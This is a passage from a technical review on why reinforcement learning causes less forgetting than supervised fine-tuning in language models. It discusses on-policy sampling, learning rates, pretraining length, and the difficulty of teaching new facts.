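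They also tested whether the benefit comes from the negative weight that reinforcement learning gives to wrong answers. On science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved other abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used negative examples but did not take its answers from the model being trained caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage mainly to training on the model's own current output, not to a KL penalty or to how the algorithm weights answers. It also reports that sampling new answers only at the start of each pass through the data could reduce forgetting efficiently.

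Differences in learning rate complicate such comparisons. For reinforcement learning on the puzzles, Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty and used a learning rate ten times lower than for fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates cause less forgetting even at the same final loss. But the fine-tuning runs on the puzzles all used the same settings, so the learning rate cannot explain the differences between those datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and no KL penalty, and still found a better trade-off with reinforcement learning.

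Forgetting depends on how the model was pretrained as well as on the fine-tuning data. In catastrophic overtraining, a model that was pretrained for longer forgets more during the same fine-tuning. Judging by perplexity alone, we would expect it to forget less, because longer pretraining normally makes the fine-tuning text less surprising. Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where the loss curves more steeply, so fine-tuning disturbs it more.

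Reinforcement learning also does not remove the difficulty with new facts. A model can discover how to solve a puzzle by trying many answers, although the reinforcement learning on the puzzles took 27,360 steps, compared with at most 4,100 for the fine-tuning. But a model is very unlikely to guess an invented author's biography. Prashant and colleagues make a similar point about training a model on its own answers with guidance from a stronger model, which works poorly when the model being trained gives the necessary text a very low probability.
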